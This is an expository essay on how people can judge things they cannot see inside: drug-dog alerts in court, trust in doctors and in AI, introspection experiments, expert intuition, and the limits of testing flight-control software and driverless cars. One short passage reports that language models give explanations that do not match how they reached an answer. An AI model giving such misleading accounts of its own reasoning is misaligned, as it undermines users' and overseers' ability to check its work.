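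Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Walla Walla, Washington, told NPR that his department mainly uses dogs to confirm what officers already suspect. He said the dogs alert about 99 per cent of the time because officers already know what is in the car. Cueing would produce the same pattern. If a dog alerts at 99 per cent of cars whether or not they contain drugs, an officer learns nothing new from its alert. Ensminger and Papet quote an Arizona judge who excluded evidence in a case involving a dog that alerted nearly every time. The handler blamed residual odour, and the judge replied that if almost every car smelled of drugs, it was hard to see why police needed a dog.

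Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, designed a certification test that can help separate these explanations. Neither the handler nor the test administrator knows where the drugs are, and Helfers chooses the hiding places by rolling dice. Sometimes this means there are no drugs to find in several searches in a row. NPR reports that some new teams failed such a sequence, and that Helfers blamed handlers who kept searching because they expected to find something.

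Long runs of empty searches are normal in some kinds of detection work. In *Insights from the field* (Sucher, Medrano and colleagues, 2026), one explosives-dog handler said that teams sometimes check about 500 cars without finding anything, and that this is very hard to reproduce in training.

### Rulings since Harris

The Florida Supreme Court withdrew its opinion after the reversal, according to Justia's *Harris v. State*. Other courts have since had to decide how to treat field records that exist and look bad. In the Idaho Supreme Court's *State of Idaho v. Joshua J. Barritt* (2026), a dog called Payk had alerted at Barritt's car, where a deputy then found methamphetamine. To keep his certification, Payk had to find every drug in a controlled test without a false alert. On the road, over about two weeks, he had alerted at seven vehicles, and police had found drugs or related evidence in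 three of them, or 43 per cent. One of the three was Barritt's car, and before that stop the figure was two out of six.

The deputy had an explanation for each of the four empty searches. He had smelled marijuana himself in one car. A second had several air fresheners, and its driver had a history of marijuana use. In the third case the driver said that a brother who used the car smoked marijuana, and in the fourth the deputy found records of the occupants' drug history. The trial judge accepted these explanations. The Idaho Supreme Court upheld the search, holding that under *Harris* it could not treat the 43 per cent figure as decisive.

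The explanations may be correct, but they would be better evidence if such signs were rarer in cars where Payk did not alert. Only two deployments in the same period ended without an alert, too few for a useful comparison. Payk alerted in the other seven. With the detection and false-alert rates of 90 and 10 per cent used above, a dog would alert in seven of nine deployments only if about 85 per cent of the cars smelled of drugs. Either the deputy was very good at choosing cars, or Payk gave more false alerts on the road than in his tests, or the nine deployments were unusual.

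Changes in cannabis law have made a dog's alert weaker evidence of a crime, even if the dog detects cannabis as well as before. In January 2025 a Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) ruled that an alert could no longer justify a search by itself if the dog could not distinguish illegal marijuana from hemp or legal medical marijuana. The court still allowed the evidence in the case before it because the police had acted in good faith.

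The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit took a different view in December 2025. The State Bar of Michigan's *United States v. Saine* (2026) summarises the decision as holding that an alert is still presumptively enough for probable cause under *Harris*, even in a state that has legalised marijuana or hemp. In April 2026, Saine's lawyers asked the US Supreme Court to review the case, arguing in the *Saine Petition* (2026) that federal and state courts disagree about whether an alert to cannabis still establishes probable cause.

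## Why patients trust doctors

A court has to judge a drug dog by its training and results because the dog cannot explain its alert. A doctor can explain a diagnosis, but most patients cannot tell whether the explanation is right. Suppose a woman has been tired for months. After a blood test, her doctor tells her that she has an underactive thyroid gland and will probably need a tablet every day for the rest of her life. She can read the number on the laboratory report, but she takes the tablets without knowing how much that number varies among healthy people or what else could have caused her result.

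A patient has many reasons to trust her doctor. The doctor went to medical school and has treated her and her neighbours before without doing them any obvious harm. A regulator issued the doctor's licence and can withdraw it, and she can sue if the doctor is careless. The doctor is also human and knows what tiredness is like, and she can guess the doctor's likely failings, such as haste or pride, from her own. The doctor can also promise to phone if the next test is abnormal, and can answer when she asks why the diagnosis isn't anaemia.

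Some of these reasons for trust are weaker than they look. Patients see little of a doctor's record, and a patient who gets better might have done so anyway. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification and was eventually convicted of fraud. Her patients very probably thought her competent, because they didn't know she was unqualified. If two decades of appointments did not expose her, patients' satisfaction is poor evidence of a psychiatrist's skill. The case also shows that how far patients can rely on a licence depends on how well doctors' qualifications are checked.

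A guide dog has training, a record and a school that judged it fit to work. It also shares some of its owner's nature, including fear and hunger. But nobody can sue it, and it cannot make a promise or answer a question. A diagnostic program may have a much longer record than any doctor, because its developers can test it on more cases than a doctor sees in a career. It never gets tired, and no penalty would matter to it, so any liability falls on the people who make or use it. If it is built on a language model, it can answer questions and produce the words of a promise. Whether those words commit anyone to anything depends partly on what trust is.

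### What trust adds to reliance

Durán and Pozzi use the term "extra factor" for whatever trust adds to reliance. The patient expects the doctor to prescribe the right drug and also to act in her interest.

For Baier, the extra factor is goodwill. As a first approximation, she describes trust as accepting that another person could harm us while not expecting them to want to. A patient entrusts her health to a doctor and leaves the doctor some discretion over how to look after it, but that discretion has limits. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He is untrustworthy as a babysitter, however kindly he means it. Similarly, a doctor who phoned a patient's employer to arrange lighter duties without asking her would betray her trust, even if the doctor acted from goodwill. *Trust*, a later set of lectures by Baier, describes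 the belief that usually underlies trust as a belief in the other person's competence as well as their goodwill.

The philosopher Karen Jones puts more weight on feeling. In her 1996 account, trust is an attitude of optimism about someone's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that they will be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. This helps explain why a patient may have good reason to think well of a doctor and still be unable to stop worrying. It also explains why a patient might be hurt to learn that her doctor was careful only because the clinic's software flags missed tests.

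However, many people trust doctors who show them no particular warmth. Nguyen cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observes that someone may trust a doctor purely for their professionalism, without expecting goodwill. A surgeon can dislike a patient and still operate carefully. Baier allows that the goodwill may be minimal, so she could count the surgeon's professionalism as goodwill. But if goodwill includes any motive for doing a job properly, it no longer explains much about what trust is.

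The political scientist Russell Hardin thought that we trust people when we believe it is in their interest to take our interests seriously, usually because they want the relationship to continue. This fits a family doctor who hopes to keep a patient for years. It fits less well in an emergency department, where patients accept treatment from doctors they will never see again, although those doctors do have a reputation to protect. Baier would count much of this as mere reliance, as when shoppers rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves. Wanting to keep a patient can also lead a doctor to give worse treatment. Durán and Pozzi cite the philosopher Philip Nickel's example of doctors who prescribe antibiotics for a common cold because they fear breaching their patients' trust.

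Katherine Hawley, another philosopher, explains trust by commitments rather than motives. On her account, to trust someone is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with a person who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to rely on the leftovers, but would have little reason to feel betrayed on a day there were none, because nobody had committed to providing them. A doctor who takes on a patient has committed to treating her properly, whether or not the doctor likes her or expects to see her again. That commitment covers only her health. Durán and Pozzi point out that a patient neither trusts nor distrusts her doctor to repair a car, since distrust is a moral criticism and the doctor never took on the job.

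Of these accounts, Hawley's seems to fit the patient best, because it explains both why she can trust a cold professional and why a careless one would betray her. It fits very young children less well. Nguyen's toddler eats whatever his father hands him, and it is hard to believe he does so because he thinks his father has made a commitment.

Nguyen defines trusting X to do something as having an attitude of not questioning that X will do it. This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that X will do it with a second disposition to turn aside doubts about the first. On this view, a patient trusts her doctor if she takes the tablets without wondering about the doctor's credentials or links to a drug company, even if she looked into both before choosing the doctor. If she gets a second opinion on every prescription, she relies on the doctor without trusting them.

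Nguyen uses a road accident to argue that trust can disappear while beliefs about other people stay the same. After an oncoming car hit his, he thought as well of the average driver's goodwill as before and relied on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer stop thinking about them. The change he describes is real, but his account leads to a different verdict on some standard cases. Kant's neighbours would count as trusting him once they stopped checking his walks against a clock, although he had promised them nothing. A patient who reads up on her condition while firmly believing in her doctor's commitment would trust the doctor on Hawley's account but perhaps not on Nguyen's. Nguyen avoids a contradiction by treating these as different forms of trust.

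A patient can have any of these attitudes and be mistaken. Alemi's patients could have believed in her goodwill, her commitment and her wish to keep them as patients, never questioned her, and still been wrong to trust her. Philosophers therefore distinguish trust, the patient's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the doctor. Patients can also wrongly doubt a good doctor, for example because of the doctor's race or sex.

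### Whether giving reasons makes people less opaque

Unlike a dog, a doctor can give a patient reasons for a decision, but those reasons may not be what led the doctor to it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published experiments suggesting that people often do not know what led them to a choice, even when they readily explain it.

In the best known of these, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it. The researchers had been trying to study the effect of smell and found the effect of position by accident. They suggested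 that shoppers may look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen the later items.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which were meant to influence their later answers. Students who had learned "ocean" and "moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of intended answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or their mother used it.

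These results show that a sincere and plausible explanation can be wrong, but not how often this happens, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. The stocking experiment was also unusual, since anyone who named a difference in quality had to be wrong.

More recent experiments found that people can be quite accurate about how they make more ordinary choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as size or kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The correlation between the two sets of weights, which would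 be 1 if they rose and fell exactly together, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

The participants might have worked out their weights by looking back over their own choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for estimating the weights accurately. The observers were less accurate than the participants, which suggests that the participants had some direct knowledge of how they chose. The participants were less good at reporting whether they had used shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute.

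A doctor comparing a list of test results is much like these participants, but one who sees at a glance that a child is seriously ill may be more like the people choosing stockings, because nobody has listed the cues in advance.

A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that researchers have misread the stocking experiment. It holds that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, and that the position of the stockings was a cause of that process, not part of it. The distinction may defend introspection, but it doesn't help the patient much. She would want to know if a dinner paid for by a drug company influenced her prescription, even if the dinner was only a cause of the doctor's deliberation and not part of it.

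A better reason to value explanations is that other people can check them and hold the doctor to them. Suppose a doctor suspects a thyroid problem and says that a normal blood count rules out anaemia. A colleague can check the blood count, even if the doctor really thought of the thyroid because the previous patient had thyroid disease. If nobody measured the blood count, the doctor has lied or been careless and may be disciplined for it. So the patient gains something from asking for reasons even when those reasons poorly describe the doctor's thinking.

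Koskinen describes a similar arrangement among scientists, who depend on colleagues whose work they often lack the expertise to check. They manage this dependence through training, peer review and written records that let others look for mistakes later. Scientists need these measures partly because their thinking is not fully transparent even to themselves. Koskinen adds that every check requires some trust in the people who carry it out. The patient likewise depends on examiners and inspectors she will never meet.

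Language models also give reasons that do not match how they reached an answer. For example, a model can add two numbers by one method and then describe the different method taught in schools. A user can check a model's reason, just as a colleague can check a doctor's, but a model, unlike a doctor, has no licence that it could lose if the reason turns out to be false.

### When an expert's intuition deserves reliance

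Doctors sometimes suspect a diagnosis before they can say why. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when people should rely on this kind of judgement. Kahneman had studied the errors of intuition and Klein the skill of people such as fire commanders, but they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A nurse who senses that a baby is developing an infection recognises the signs much as someone notices that a friend looks tired.

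They concluded that such skill can develop only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that are regularly connected with what the expert is trying to judge, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses often meet both conditions. No amount of experience can give this skill to stock pickers or long-term political forecasters, because the outcomes they try to predict are close to unpredictable.

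Kahneman and Klein warn against using an expert's confidence as a guide, because people feel equally sure of good and bad intuitions. They also warn that skill in one task may not extend to another in the same profession. An earlier review of expertise they cite listed doctors among both the professionals who perform well and those who perform badly, depending on the task. The patient should therefore ask how doctors find out when they are wrong about this kind of case. For an underactive thyroid the answer is reassuring, since family doctors see many tired patients and a blood test soon shows whether they were right to suspect it. A psychiatrist who predicts how a patient will be in five years may never learn the outcome.

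Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and they would have been safer without him. Like von Osten with Clever Hans, he was unknowingly producing the successes that impressed him.

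Kahneman and Klein also discuss when a mechanical rule should replace an expert. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with such rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein think the rules have an advantage when cues are weak because they detect those cues better and apply them the same way every time.

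Applying these conditions requires some knowledge of the situation in which the expert learned, but not of what happens in the expert's brain. The conditions are also useful for learning machines, but meeting them is not enough. The image classifier that recognised horses by a tag in the corner had a valid cue and correct labels throughout its training, but still learned the wrong thing.

### Trusting AI systems or only relying on them

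In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) replies that AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. It compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that someone will do what we rely on them to do, whatever their motive. The affective account, held by Baier and Jones, requires goodwill from the trusted person. The normative account requires that the trusted person act because they ought to.

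On the rational, affective and normative accounts, trust involves confidence in the other party, a belief in their competence and some vulnerability to what they do. A passenger in a self-driving car can meet all of these conditions. But the car has no feelings towards its passengers and nobody can hold it responsible, so on Ryan's view it cannot betray anyone or have the motives that the affective and normative accounts require. It satisfies only the rational account, which Ryan argues describes reliance rather than trust.

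Ryan was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. Present-day language models handle a very wide range of tasks, but that does not by itself make them care about anyone or answer for their mistakes. Their range and their fluent talk about users' welfare make it more tempting to credit them with goodwill. Ryan's argument still applies to them unless they have something that deserves to be called a motive or a commitment.

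Other philosophers define trust in ways that allow people to trust AI, and Durán and Pozzi survey several of these accounts. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues hold that a doctor trusts a diagnostic program when the doctor relies on it without monitoring it. Nickel holds that people trust an AI system when they give it discretion, for example by letting a program decide which patients a clinic sees first. They expect the program to do what it is supposed to do, but its designers bear responsibility if it fails. A third group argues that AI systems have minimal agency, enough to carry commitments. Nguyen treats trust as an unquestioning attitude, which people can take toward a program as easily as toward a rope.

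Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "trust". Ryan could accept that doctors stop monitoring programs and still decline to call this trust. But the choice of word has consequences. If only beings with motives can be trusted, then only they can be distrusted, and a patient who says she distrusts her hospital's software is making a mistake. She would have to call it unreliable, which leaves out any complaint that somebody has let her down.

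She could direct that complaint at the people who built the software. According to the philosopher Margit Sutrop, whose view Durán and Pozzi also describe, trust in AI is really trust in its designers and developers. This fits the way people treat lifts and aircraft, and it places responsibility on people who can be held accountable for their work. Nguyen objects that builders do not always understand or control what they have built. A developer may be honest and careful, as von Osten was, and still train a system to respond to the wrong thing.

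Developers are also usually companies, and it is not obvious that anyone can trust a company. Bennett (2023) explains in *Trusting groups* that Hawley doubted this because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not apply to groups. Durán and Pozzi see no great difficulty in calling the World Health Organization trustworthy. Companies make commitments, in contracts for example, and courts can enforce them. That gives customers a reason to rely on a company even if Hawley was right.

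Koskinen also considers treating a person and an AI application as a single extended agent, with the person responsible for the whole. A doctor who uses a diagnostic program would answer for its output as if it were the doctor's own judgement, which would give the patient someone to question and, if necessary, sue. But Koskinen finds that this fits badly with the usual account of trust among scientists, because the person would be vouching for something they cannot follow. The doctor could tell the patient how often the program had been right, but not why it was right in her case. Programs that read mammograms also raise the question of whether that should be enough.

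### How people treat AI systems

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews psychological research on how people trust AI. In one study it cites, participants thought it made sense to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". People judge AI on its performance and on whether it seems ethical and sincere. Performance matters more for map software, for example, while moral qualities matter more for autonomous drones that kill. Many people therefore seem to look for something like Baier's goodwill in machines, whether or not machines have it.

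What people say about trusting AI does not reliably predict what they do. In a study across several cultures, participants said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but they changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing either. In other studies, people said they trusted a system but then did not use it. A hospital checking whether its doctors relied too heavily on a program would learn more by watching what they did when the program was wrong than by giving them a questionnaire.

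Everett and colleagues also distinguish how trustworthy a system is from how trustworthy it seems. Developers can make a system safer, but they cannot program people's impressions of it, which people form quickly and from slight cues. The evidence is mixed on whether explaining how a system works makes people trust it more. More trust is not always better, since researchers have found people relying too much on AI in financial decisions and in telling enemy fighters from civilians.

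Two experiments bear on Ryan's worry that talk of trusting AI draws responsibility away from people. In simulated flights, participants with automated recommendations missed more problems and took more wrong actions than participants without them. In a simulated drone strike, people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI had helped. Neither experiment shows that the word "trust" caused the effect, since having a machine's advice may be enough. But if doctors react the same way, giving them a diagnostic program could weaken one of a patient's best reasons for accepting a diagnosis, which is that the doctor expects to answer for it.

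## Flight-control software and the limits of testing

In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The first passengers on a new model board it before it has any record in passenger service. Like lift passengers, they rely on engineers who understand the machine, and on a regulator that checks the engineers' reasoning.

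### How engineers argue that an airliner is safe

The argument begins with a list of what each system must do. Engineers then ask what would happen if the system stopped doing it or did it at the wrong moment. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, grades these failures by severity and sets a limit on how often they may happen. A major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's work, may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. A hazardous failure, which could kill a few people or overwhelm the crew, may happen about once in ten million. A catastrophic failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and each kind may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

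The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They therefore allowed one such accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them.

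The permitted failure rate is a rough figure, but it is not absurdly strict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. If one critical system fails at the permitted rate, there is about a one in ten chance that it will fail somewhere in the fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems.

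Engineers next analyze how the parts could fail. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they suppose that a component breaks in each way they can foresee and trace the effects up to the whole aircraft. In a fault tree analysis, they start from a disaster, such as loss of control, and look for the combinations of failures that could cause it. With very narrow exceptions, the FAA does not accept a design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is, so a vital function needs a backup.

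Backups greatly improve reliability if they fail independently. Suppose an aircraft has three computers, any one of which can fly it, and each breaks down once in 10,000 hours. The chance that all three break down in the same hour is one in a trillion. But if a fire or a burst tyre would knock out all three once in ten million hours, the chance of losing them all in a given hour is close to one in ten million, and the reliability of each computer hardly affects it. Engineers therefore also look for causes that could disable several parts at once.

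Software needs different treatment from hardware because its failures come from design mistakes rather than wear. Three computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake on the same input. Nobody can test every input to a complex system, so the FAA accepts what it calls development assurance. Engineers check that the requirements are complete and correct, then review and test the program against them, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. They may also prove mathematically that the code has certain properties. A safety assessment combines the evidence into one argument that the requirements would keep the aircraft safe, the program meets them and the hardware will keep running it.

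The arithmetic in this argument covers the hardware. Littlewood and Strigini quote the avionics software standard of the time, which set no number for the probability of remaining errors because its drafters had found no way of estimating it that they could trust. *Design for Validation* reports a similar admission about the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls. The head of avionics at the British regulator that certified the aircraft acknowledged that the agency could not fully verify its software.

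### What a failure-free record can support

Testing might seem able to supply the missing number. A program is either correct or not, so it may seem odd to speak of its failure rate, but the world feeds it inputs that nobody can predict. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), start from this point. If a program receives *K* inputs an hour and has a constant small probability *p* of failing on each, its chance of getting through *t* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *Kt*. That is very close to

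exp(−*λt*),

where *λ* = *Kp* is the failure rate per hour and exp(*x*) means the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

Suppose a system runs for *t* hours without failing. If its true failure rate were 3/*t*, the chance of this would be exp(−3), or just under 5 per cent, and with any higher rate it would be smaller still. Engineers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/*t*. This means that a system with a higher rate would pass the test less than one time in twenty, not that this particular system has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the limit.

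A thousand hours without a failure thus support a failure rate no higher than 3 in 1,000 per hour. For a rate of one in a billion per hour, 3/*t* must equal 1/1,000,000,000, so *t* is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one test system running day and night.

Testing more systems at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. Butler and Finelli consider a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one system, and 114 years with 10,000 systems. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

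Littlewood and Strigini ask a question closer to a passenger's concern, which is how likely the system is to keep working. Their answer follows if an observer begins by giving every possible value of *λ* equal weight, as someone with no idea of the rate might. After *t* hours without a failure, each value keeps a weight proportional to exp(−*λt*), since that is how likely a system with that rate was to survive the test. The probability of surviving another *s* hours is the weighted average of exp(−*λs*) over all values of *λ*:

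∫ exp(−*λ*(*t* + *s*)) d*λ* ÷ ∫ exp(−*λt*) d*λ* = *t* / (*t* + *s*).

When *s* equals *t*, the formula gives one half, so a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has only an even chance of running for *t* more. The chance is higher over shorter periods. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of completing a ten-hour flight is 1,000/1,010, or about 99 per cent, which is still too low for flight-control software.

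An observer who starts with good reasons for optimism will reach a better figure, but that figure will rest mostly on the optimism rather than on the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must in effect have believed in the million hours before the test began. They also find that choosing between their approach and the classical one makes little difference here, since the two usually agree to within a factor of ten and the gap between the hours wanted and the hours tested is many times larger.

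### Fixing faults, and writing the program three times

Testers usually fix each fault they find and carry on testing, so the program should improve and its early failures should count for less in estimates of its reliability. Statistical models of this process can predict modest levels of reliability quite well. But the faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first, and each later one takes longer to find and improves reliability less when fixed. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

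Butler and Finelli extended such a trend for six experimental programs until each met the standard for a flight-critical system. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Another idea is to use redundancy, as hardware designers do. Separate teams write three versions of a program from the same specification, and the computers use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. Testers could not measure such a low rate directly, but they could measure each version's failure rate and calculate the combined rate by multiplying.

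The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and experiments suggest that they often don't. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent versions would have produced. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone to handle. When one version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so a second version is more likely to fail on it too.

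Very good programs may still fail independently even though ordinary ones do not. Butler and Finelli show why testing could not settle this. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but these actually do so once in ten million. After a century of testing, the engineers would most likely have seen no shared failure and might conclude that the versions were independent, even though shared failures were about a thousand times more frequent than they thought.

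A mathematical proof does not require waiting for failures. Littlewood and Strigini thought that better tools could greatly reduce errors in proofs. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and they were more worried that this description might not match the aircraft.

### How the argument has changed since 1993

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 newsletter article by the same authors, stood by their main conclusion. Cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation, but relying on those simulations requires showing that the simulated conditions are right and that the program checking the output does not miss mistakes.

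They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system. A program that shuts down a nuclear reactor acts only when something has gone wrong, so engineers count demands instead of hours. By the 3/*t* rule, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure support a failure rate no worse than one in 10,000, the lowest rate that British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s let anyone assume for such software. A computer can simulate 30,000 demands. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Flight control is much harder because the computers must handle ten or more inputs correctly every second for the whole flight.

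Some engineers concluded from the 1993 result that demanding probabilities for design faults wasted effort and invited self-delusion. Others took it as proof that regulators had been right to certify software without a numerical probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini replied that anyone choosing between certification methods must judge which would lead to fewer accidents, and that this is a judgement about probability even if nobody writes down a figure. Their argument is good, but it doesn't provide an estimate of that probability.

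Their most useful refinement is to ask how probable it is that a program has no dangerous faults at all. Suppose reviews and proofs justify 99 per cent confidence that it has none. A faultless program never fails, so the program has at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving any period. The even-chance result does not apply, because it assigns zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Knowledge of the design can therefore support a long prediction that a test record cannot. But the 99 per cent figure needs justification, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

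### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor on the side of the nose indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

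On the Indonesian flight, that sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their October 2019 final report that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up more than twenty times. The program was doing what Boeing had designed it to do. Engineers could have proved that the code met its specification, because the mistake was in the specification itself.

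MCAS could be triggered by a single sensor, and this design passed Boeing's safety assessment because Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it with the usual controls and switches. Boeing therefore classed such a movement in normal flight as "major". If it had been classed as "catastrophic", the rule against single failures would have applied, and Boeing could not have let one sensor trigger MCAS. According to the Indonesian investigators, the "major" classification also meant that MCAS did not need the more rigorous failure analysis required for worse classes. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at a time, but kept the classification.

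In a September 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the tail without their command, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to make sense of all this at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS before the first crash.

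Earlier 737s had no MCAS, so their long service could not have exposed the problem. A more careful calculation of sensor failures would not have exposed it either if it had kept the same assumption about how the crew would respond. A simulator session that began with a broken sensor might have. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much.

In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time, using simulator or flight tests if necessary. It also asks them to document failures and pilots' response times more clearly, as Congress required in a law passed after the crashes. The FAA still does not think anyone can put a reliable probability on pilot error, so an airliner's safety argument still depends partly on a record of how people behave.

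### Driverless cars

Engineers can analyse many parts of a driverless car, such as its brakes and their backups, as they would an aircraft's. But the software that recognises a cyclist has usually learned to do so from examples, so reviewers have no written rule to compare with a requirement. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*, the car's software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and could not predict her path. Engineers can include a broken camera in a list of possible failures, but they cannot list everyone whom a trained network might misjudge when the camera is working.

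Outsiders depend heavily on the record for evidence about such parts. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how long that record would have to be for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning that gives 3/*t*, with miles in place of hours, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles at the time.

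Real fleets will have some fatal crashes. If a fleet's true rate matched the human one, measuring it to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the approximation.

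Google's project became the company Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The second figure amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but luck could hardly explain the difference between it and the 29 or so crashes that a fleet only twice as safe as human drivers would have had.

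These are Waymo's figures about its own product, but they rest on crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data for others to check. They also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The comparison leaves out motorways, and the cities involved have little snow. Analysts have also pointed to the cars' use of pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day, and human drivers crash more often late at night.

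Waymo's total is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but this does not settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths. RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and its benchmark is the average death rate for all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes and does not report them separately. Brookings cites a tougher benchmark, an estimate by the safety researcher Philip Koopman that unimpaired drivers may go about 200 million miles between deaths. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars match that rate, Waymo would need 600 million miles without a death.

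### What an update does to a record

The 3/*t* rule and the even-chance result hold only for an unchanged system, so strictly speaking, an update resets the count of failure-free hours to zero.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an update that only fixes a known fault can introduce a new one, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault may be. Engineers have to run the updated program for a long time without seeing the fix cause trouble before they can be confident that it is even as reliable as it was before the last failure. Data on some large, old systems suggest that eventually the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

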